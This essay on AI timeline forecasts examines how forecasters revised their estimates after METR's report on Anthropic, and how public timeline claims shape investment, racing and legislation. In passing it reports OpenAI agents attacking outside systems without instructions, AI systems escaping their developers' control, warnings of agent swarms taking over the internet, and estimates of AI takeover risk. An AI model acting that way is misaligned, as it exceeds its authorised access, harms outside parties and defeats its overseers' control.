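METR published its report on Anthropic on November 5, and within two weeks several well-known forecasters had announced shorter timelines. Lifland and colleagues revised theirs on November 10. Three days later, Patel explained why he now expects superintelligence by 2030 in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Christiano gave his figures in an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), and the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström responded the next day in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026).

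| Who | Earlier view | View in November | Main new evidence cited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues | 50% for SAR before 2029 (Kokotajlo, the team's shortest timeline) | SAR probably in 2027 | METR's report, the "single biggest source" |
| Patel | Superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 | AI's progress on checkable problems; METR's report |
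| Christiano | No figure given | About a 1/3 chance of superintelligence within a year, if nobody slows down | Hundreds of mathematics results in about a month; METR's report |
| Häggström | Already shortening | Transformative change may be months away | Christiano's interview |
| Mowshowitz | Already short | SAR in 2027 somewhat under 50% | METR's report, which changed his view only slightly |

Christiano uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling. His more widely quoted figure of about 10% is the probability of an AI takeover within a year.

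A listener who hasn't read METR's report should give a second speaker's agreement much less weight if he relies on the same report as the first speaker than if he has separate evidence. Suppose the first speaker has raised her probability from 20% to 43%. If the second has separate evidence and is just as reliable, with the same 90% chance of making the claim if it is true and 30% if it is false, his agreement should raise her probability to 69%. If he has only read the same report, he will probably agree with the first speaker whether or not the report is right. If he would agree 95% of the time when the claim is true and 90% when it is false, her probability should rise only from 43% to 44%.

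The difference grows quickly with the number of speakers. Five independent speakers, each with a ratio of 3, would take her from 20% to 98%. If the first has a ratio of 3 and each of the other four adds only a little independent judgment, with a ratio of 1.1, she should end up at about 52%.

The five in the table are much closer to the second case. All of them cite METR's report or someone who relied on it, and METR's evidence came from Anthropic. Some of them also work together. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project for help researching and writing his essay. Cotra, who was among the first to argue publicly that the report implied much shorter timelines, thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Häggström is furthest from the data, since he was influenced partly by the reputation of Christiano, who was himself influenced partly by METR.

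Christiano and Patel probably add more evidence than the others. Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and sits on its safety committee, so he might know things the public doesn't. But he told Patel he was speaking as a private citizen, and *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports only public reasons for his view, so listeners shouldn't assume he has secret evidence. Patel has no such position, but he used to doubt short timelines. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he describes himself as one of the main people who had argued for a year and a half that current models' weak learning abilities limit their usefulness. Because he started as a doubter, his change of mind is better evidence than a believer's growing confidence would be.

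Agreement among people who read the same report also has some value, because one of them would probably have noticed an obvious mistake in METR's reasoning. Their agreement makes it more likely that they understood the report correctly, but it can't show that Anthropic's data are representative or that METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly.

Others read the same report and stayed much more cautious. Three weeks later, Erdil still gave about a 20% chance of AI that beats experts before 2029. Tadepalli had first written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but on November 22 he wrote that people were updating too quickly. Anyone who follows only announcements of shorter timelines will miss most such people, because few forecasters publish an essay to say they haven't changed their minds.

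Tadepalli also calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". The averaging rule for credences can be used to test this. Suppose a forecaster gave SAR in 2027 a 30% chance before the report, thought there was a 25% chance that METR would find an acceleration this large, and rose to 50% when it did. She should have been prepared to drop to about 23% if METR had found less, so that the two possibilities, weighted by their probabilities, averaged 30%. If she would have stayed at 30%, either her 50% is too high or her earlier 30% was too low.

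### Was the news already out?

Mowshowitz thinks many forecasters' earlier estimates were wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research, and he asks why people needed "three people from METR" to believe it. He was surprised that METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. He argues that forecasters who changed their estimates a lot in November should have made much of that change earlier.

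This is partly right, but a listener could reasonably have waited. Suppose she started at 20% and gave the companies' statements a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 because of their commercial interest. She would have been at 27% before METR's report. If she then gave the report a ratio of 3, because METR had less reason to exaggerate, she should have jumped to 53%. We would therefore expect a big change in November from someone who had sensibly distrusted the companies.

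So Mowshowitz's complaint depends on whether the companies deserved more trust. On this question they probably did, since Anthropic's earlier estimate of at least 1.5 is consistent with METR's results. Listeners should give somewhat more weight to Anthropic's next statement about its own speed. They shouldn't give the same credit to its statements about when superintelligence will arrive, which METR didn't check.

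Mowshowitz also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility, though he thinks a forecaster who gives it a negligible chance is clearly wrong. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody slowed AI down and nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) existed by the end of 2028.

### What readers can't see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions and say where they depended on the removed material. Even Cotra, who works at METR, did not see the full version. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

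Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this reasoning but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

People outside METR and Anthropic must therefore take much of the report on trust too. METR has some independence. It controlled its own methods and conclusions, and it takes no payment for such work, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* for the Associated Press. But AI companies give it access and free use of their models, which it needs for its research. METR also relied on Anthropic's records and interviews, and neither asked for nor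 received access to the unreleased models.

If Anthropic removed only what would help competitors, the missing evidence should mostly be methods that work and measurements of how well they work. Mowshowitz takes METR to be hinting that its full case is stronger than its public one. He may be right, but METR also writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Brinsa, METR's team did not all agree on the size of the speed-up, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of it came from AI. Publishing everything would have let experts examine the evidence, but they might still have disagreed about it.

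Tadepalli gives an example of a question that outsiders can't settle. METR ruled out training computation as the explanation for the acceleration, but not faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers are getting more done has reason to give them more chips. In Greenblatt's model, twice the usual computing power for experiments makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI. If Anthropic's computing power for experiments grew that much, AI contributed less than many readers assumed. Unlike Anthropic, those readers don't know how much it grew.

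### Evidence about motive

On the one occasion when an outside group compared public and private claims, Anthropic had claimed less in public. Leaders who exaggerate to impress investors would be expected to do the opposite. The company's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as large but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a factor above 2 plausible, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

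This is evidence against simple hype, but not evidence that the reporting is disinterested. A factor of 2 is also a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. A company may want investors to think its AI is powerful and still prefer not to announce that it has crossed a safety threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but judged that those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though Cotra thinks it already had.

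Statements that go against the speaker's interests are usually better evidence. Amodei called on the industry in September to slow down, while his company was preparing to sell shares. But a slowdown that applied to everyone would hurt a leading company much less than stopping alone, and the call also signals to investors that Anthropic's technology is extraordinarily powerful. Christiano's statement is harder to explain by a commercial motive. He said that AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which would halt that work for at least several months at the company whose foundation he helps oversee.

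When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he risked losing millions of dollars in equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, according to Web Directions' *AI 2027*, a summary of a podcast he recorded with Alexander. That is good evidence that he is sincere, but it doesn't show that his forecast is accurate. He also has a reputation for expecting superintelligence soon, and his team argues for a pause, which is easier to justify if superintelligence is close. However, his early date probably led him to want a pause more than the reverse.

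Money does not appear to be the main influence on timelines, because people's dates don't consistently match their financial stakes. Altman and Musk have stakes in AI companies and give early dates, while the Princeton computer scientist Narayanan has no such stake and gives late ones. But Kokotajlo, who works at a small research group, gives earlier dates than most company leaders. Skeptics can have commercial interests too. LeCun's company is building an alternative to large language models, so it benefits if investors believe those models are a dead end.

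No published study seems to have isolated the effect of a financial stake on AI forecasts. Comparing company heads with the LEAP panel can't isolate it, because the two groups also differ in what they have seen and in what they believed before they chose their careers. Researchers could do better by comparing employees at the same company who have the same access but own very different amounts of its stock, or by asking the same people for their timelines before and after they sell their shares.

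## What public timeline claims do

Forecasts may be influenced by money, and they also influence where it goes. When a well-known person gives a date for superintelligence, investors may buy shares, engineers may change jobs and legislators may draft bills. Any of these responses can change when superintelligence arrives.

People announce timelines for several purposes, and each purpose has its own test of success.

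| Purpose | Example | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting a belief | Clark gives a 60% chance that AI will train its own successor by the end of 2028 | He doesn't believe it, or his probabilities prove badly calibrated |
| Warning | Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the internet | Nobody acts in time, or the danger was never real |
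| Promising | Altman sets OpenAI the goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 | OpenAI doesn't build one |
| Recruiting | A founder tells engineers that the next three years will decide how AI turns out | The engineers stay where they are |
| Persuading | Amodei argues that Congress must start now because AI moves faster than legislation | Congress isn't convinced |

A warning can succeed by making the feared event less likely. If companies respond to Amodei's warning by securing their agents, and no swarm ever takes over the internet, he will have got what he wanted, though some people might mistakenly count the warning as a failed prediction.

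One sentence can serve several of these purposes at once. In June, Amodei wrote that powerful AI was likely if scaling laws continued "for only a year or two longer". He was reporting a conditional belief and using it to persuade legislators to hurry. An investor could read the same sentence as an estimate of when Anthropic would have an immensely valuable product, and an engineer could read it as a reason to join soon. Similarly, Quartz compared an essay Amodei published in January to a threat assessment but said it "also reads as a positioning statement".

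### How promises attract money

Sociologists of expectations study how claims about a technology's future affect its development. Harro van Lente, one of the field's founders, described in the 1990s how promises turn into requirements. Researchers say a technology will be able to do something, and funders pay them to make it happen. The researchers then have to deliver, so they set targets and divide up the work. Rivals see this and start their own programs for fear of being left behind.

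*A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) argues that expectations matter most before a product reaches the market, when investment has to continue even though nobody has yet shown that the product is useful. The editorial *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) describes expectations as pictures of future technology that people hold and circulate now, so researchers can study their effects without waiting to see whether they come true. *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* points out that formal forecasts are only a small part of this activity. A podcast remark by Altman may reach far more investors than a carefully worded LEAP survey.

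Attracting money doesn't guarantee success. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars founded in 2002, observes that early hype about a new field often far exceeds what the field eventually achieves, and Brown describes cycles of hype and disappointment in biotechnology. A promise can help make itself true only if money and effort can remove the obstacles. Confident forecasts should help a good deal if AI mainly needs more chips, but if it needs an idea nobody has had, as LeCun believes, the money they attract may mostly fund more work on the wrong methods.

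Moore's Law is the best example of a forecast that helped bring about what it predicted. Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate, and chipmakers later built their shared plans around that rate. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to that rate. But equipment suppliers could use Moore's Law to work out what they had to deliver and when, which they can't do with "AGI by 2028". Amodei's forecast that the industry will triple its computing capacity each year is a closer parallel, since a power company can plan for a number of gigawatts.

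Anthropic's stock market filing shows how much money can depend on expectations. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has about $131 billion on hand and has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power. It can afford this only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep providing money. Mowshowitz says that its core business plan is to "close the loop" through recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't.

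The same filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls the risk factors the wildest in the history of such filings. They run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly. Mills and Mowshowitz can both be right, since a warning that is extreme for a prospectus may still be mild by Amodei's standards.

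American law gives companies a reason to word their forecasts as beliefs, writing "we believe powerful AI could arrive by 2028" rather than "powerful AI will arrive by 2028". In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in an offering document is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. Such an opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for it.

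None of this shows that timelines caused the investment. Anthropic's investors can also look at its revenue. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) mentions two consecutive profitable quarters and the company's claim of a $30 trillion market. Brown and Michael's account better fits a younger company such as the startup Recursive Superintelligence, whose investors probably relied mostly on expectations.

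Sarma and colleagues rate capital investment as a robust sign of where AI is heading, and specific dates as a weak one. But if confident dates help attract capital, investment is a less independent signal than it seems. A forecaster who shortens her timeline because investment is rising would then be partly double-counting other people's forecasts.

### Racing, slowing down and hiring

A company that believes the first automated researcher will bring a lasting lead has more reason to hurry if it expects one soon. A six-month delay could lose it the lead if it expects one in 2027, but would hardly matter if it expects one in 2040. A leading company can also speed up its rivals. Amodei says Anthropic has more influence on other companies' safety practices when it is ahead, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

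In September, however, Amodei used a short timeline to argue for slowing down. He cited AI's growing part in its own development and an incident in which OpenAI's agents, without instructions to do so, attacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He said a more capable swarm of agents, equally badly aligned, might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access at every leading company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt at global coordination. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying their dangers.

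Altman and Musk quickly endorsed the proposal, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Altman also promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI. The essay may have prompted this public commitment, but it didn't start the discussion, since Altman said in his reply that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*).

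Others saw the warning as a bid for power. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei was making the case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf concluded instead that if the danger is serious, companies racing for market share shouldn't set the pace. Berkowitz doubted that any company would restrain itself without knowing that its competitors would too. Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing supports this doubt, since he thinks it commits the company to accept evaluators on its own but to slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

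Governments face a similar choice. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to slow down, but also wants to keep advanced chips from China so that an authoritarian state doesn't build powerful AI first. At the end of September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact calling for "four layers of controls and auditing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Within days, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

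Two governments could accept the same date for superintelligence and do opposite things. A government will speed up AI development if it mainly fears a rival getting there first, and slow it down if it mainly fears losing control of the technology.

There is less evidence that timeline claims affect recruitment. Sarma and colleagues say optimistic forecasts attract talent, which is plausible because people want to work on something important while it is happening. But Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. A frightening timeline can also drive people away. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, and Kokotajlo had left OpenAI earlier.

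### From a timeline to a law

Amodei's June essay makes the most direct argument from a short timeline to faster legislation:

1. If scaling laws hold for another year or two, powerful AI is likely.
2. Congress can take several years to act.
3. A law that Congress starts only when powerful AI appears will therefore come too late.
4. So Congress should act now. It should require companies to test and audit their most advanced models, and block the release of those that fail, much as the aviation regulator does with aircraft.

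How urgently a law is needed depends heavily on the timeline. If a law takes three years to pass, Amodei's February hunch implies about a 50% chance that powerful AI will arrive first. The LEAP experts' answers implied about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, which at a constant yearly rate gives only about 5% in the first three years.

The case for testing depends on evidence of danger as well as on the timeline. Amodei admits that in 2023 and 2024 there was a high risk that early rules would miss the real dangers, because nobody knew what form those dangers would take. He changed his mind largely because Claude Mythos Preview had shown that AI could threaten computer security. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2045 could accept that evidence and support the same tests, though perhaps less urgently.

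The clearest case of an official repeating a timeline is a speech that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave to a budget conference in May 2025. She said that AI had once seemed likely to approach human reasoning only around 2050, but that the Commission now expected this in 2026. After the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked for the evidence, it emerged that the claim relied on statements by three company heads, Amodei, Altman and Huang, but left out their definitions and most of their caveats. Scientists wrote an open letter asking her to retract the claim.

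In the United States, a warning that included a date added urgency to a bill already in preparation. Gold (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that an Anthropic researcher's resignation "jolted awake" some lawmakers. The researcher had said that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". That date is for a catastrophe, not for the arrival of superintelligence, but few listeners will have distinguished the two. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on the bill, and Cruz said its purpose was to address catastrophic biological and nuclear threats, without mentioning a timeline.

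Other legislators made their case without a date. The week before, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office had published *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which announced legislation to permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. The announcement relies on recent incidents in which AI systems escaped their developers' control, and on companies' unfulfilled pledges to stop if that happened. A Senate bill from the previous year, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, opens by citing the risks of "rapidly advancing" AI. Incidents and a general sense that AI is advancing quickly may influence legislators as much as any forecast does.

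Some experimental evidence suggests that dates alone have little effect on public opinion. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave Americans different dates for the arrival of transformative AI. Earlier dates did little to change which policies people supported. But an abstract date in a survey is a weak test compared with weeks of news about a resignation and a hacking incident.

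Officials often neglect forecasts. Sarma and colleagues think this is partly because a probability alone doesn't help officials choose between policies. An official who hears that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2029 still doesn't know whether an export control or a testing law would change that figure. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasts that give a separate probability of AGI arriving under each policy.

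### Forecasts that change what happens

The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, using the example of a sound bank that fails because depositors hear it is about to fail and withdraw their money. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, as when a warning of traffic jams persuades enough drivers to stay at home.

If people act on a forecast, the forecaster has to account for how their actions change the outcome. Suppose superintelligence would have a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if she published nothing, but every ten percentage points in her published forecast frighten governments into lowering that chance by five points. Publishing 60% would lower the chance to 30%, making her forecast far too high, while publishing 40% would lower it to 40%, matching her forecast.

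Now suppose publicity attracts money instead. The chance would be 20% if she said nothing, and every ten percentage points in her published estimate raise it by six. If she publishes her honest private estimate of 20%, the chance rises to 32%, which makes her estimate too low. Only an estimate of 50% would still be accurate after she published it.

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast can be accurate even when people react to it, as long as their response has no sudden jumps. But political responses do have sudden jumps. Suppose a government will order a pause if a respected forecaster says 50% or more, and that superintelligence has a 70% chance without the pause and a 10% chance with it. Any forecast of 50% or more makes the true chance 10%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 70%. No single number can be right, but the forecaster can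 accurately publish the separate probabilities with and without a pause.

In the November post that gives their 2027 forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), Lifland and colleagues also called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or pace AI development. The forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, so if the post helps bring about a pause, the forecast will be untested rather than wrong.

That is fair, but it could become an excuse. Suppose companies spend a few extra months on safety checks and a SAR arrives in 2029. Critics will say the team was wrong, and the team could reply that the checks were a substantial slowdown. To prevent this dispute, forecasters would have to specify in advance what counts as a slowdown and how much delay they expect it to cause.

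A slowdown also makes the outcome less useful for comparing forecasters. If nobody slows down and AI hasn't beaten every expert before 2029, someone who trusted Kokotajlo and Erdil equally should put 62% of her trust in Erdil. But if governments impose a strict pause, under which Kokotajlo would have given AI a 5% chance of beating every expert before 2029 and Erdil 2%, the same outcome should raise her trust in Erdil only from 50% to 51%.

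A forecaster's influence over the outcome can also make a correct forecast hard to interpret. If OpenAI builds an automated researcher by March 2028, Altman's date will have been right partly because he directed thousands of people and billions of dollars toward meeting it. An equally accurate forecast by someone with no influence over the outcome would be better evidence of foresight.

### Should forecasters publish numbers?

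The case for publishing probabilities is that they make disagreements easier to see, allow forecasts to be scored, and help people prepare. Kokotajlo and Erdil could both say that superintelligence "might come soon", but once they gave probabilities, listeners could see how far apart they were and trace most of the gap to their disagreement about the software-only singularity. An engineer deciding whether to start a six-year degree, or an agency deciding whether to write an emergency plan this year, needs to know roughly how likely the early dates are.

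One objection is that numbers look more exact than they are. Sarma and colleagues advise officials to treat specific years as tentative, and point out that military planners prepare for an invasion of Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They think it matters little to decision-makers whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030. That seems wrong for a law that takes three years to pass, but right for many slower investments, such as building up technical expertise in government.

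Public timeline claims also spread dates more widely than the conditions attached to them. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who studied nuclear missile guidance, found that the people who produced technical knowledge were often less certain of it than users who were committed to the technology but not involved in the research. Timelines seem prone to the same problem, since a reporter can repeat "2027" more easily than a probability distribution. Definitions get lost too. Basu reports that on the day of the White House accord, Trump ordered the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, so an official document could now use the term for an ordinary chatbot.

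People who avoid giving numbers can still be misquoted. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away or "considerably further out". He added that more drastic action would require "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he was warning of an "imminent" danger of civilization-level damage. Amodei was partly responsible for the confusion, because he wrote that nothing in the essay was meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood", then said there was a "strong chance" that powerful AI could come very soon. A probability would have been clearer than either phrase.

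The most serious objection to public timeline claims may be that people stop listening when the dates pass. Amodei blames sensational claims about AI risk in 2023 and 2024 for a backlash that left the issue polarized. *AI 2027* could provoke a similar reaction, because the year in its title is earlier than its authors' median dates. Kokotajlo then moved his date to around 2030 in late 2025 and back to 2027 a year later. Sarma and colleagues call the move to 2030 a healthy response to evidence, but someone who reads only headlines could reasonably conclude that he keeps changing his mind.

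Yudkowsky opposes giving dates but thinks people should prepare anyway. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he begins with an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke seep into a room where people were filling in forms. 75% of people who were alone reported the smoke, but only 10% did when two actors in the room ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works mainly by letting everyone know that they can react without looking foolish.

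In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that no event will make everyone agree AGI is near. Until it arrives, there will be tasks that machines can't do, and skeptics can point to those. Even experts close to a breakthrough may not see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew two years later. Anyone who waits for experts to agree that AGI is near will therefore probably wait too long.

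The events of September 2026 partly test Yudkowsky's argument that there may be warning signs of AGI, but none that will settle for everyone whether it is near. The incidents at OpenAI and the researcher's resignation made it much more acceptable to worry in public, and rival company heads agreed within hours that the industry should slow down. This was the closest thing to an alarm so far, but it was about AI escaping control, and experts still disagree about how near superintelligence is. So far Yudkowsky seems to be right, though his argument is a reason to prepare under uncertainty and doesn't show that AGI is close.

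In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky explained why he refused to name years. He thought that naming them harmed clear thinking, and feared that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than the intuitions behind them. He also worried about the effect of timelines on people's mental health. He admitted, though, that his behavior implied a median well before 2050.

Yudkowsky's worry about mental health is reasonable, but the rest of his position leaves other people little to check, because they can't score an intuition or find out why it differs from their own. He has accepted odds on narrower events, including the Olympiad gold medal and the end of the world by 2030. Forecasters who distrust dates for AGI could do the same with events expected in the next year or two, such as an AI inventing a training method as good as a human team's. Readers could then learn something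 about the forecasters' judgment before any date for superintelligence passes.
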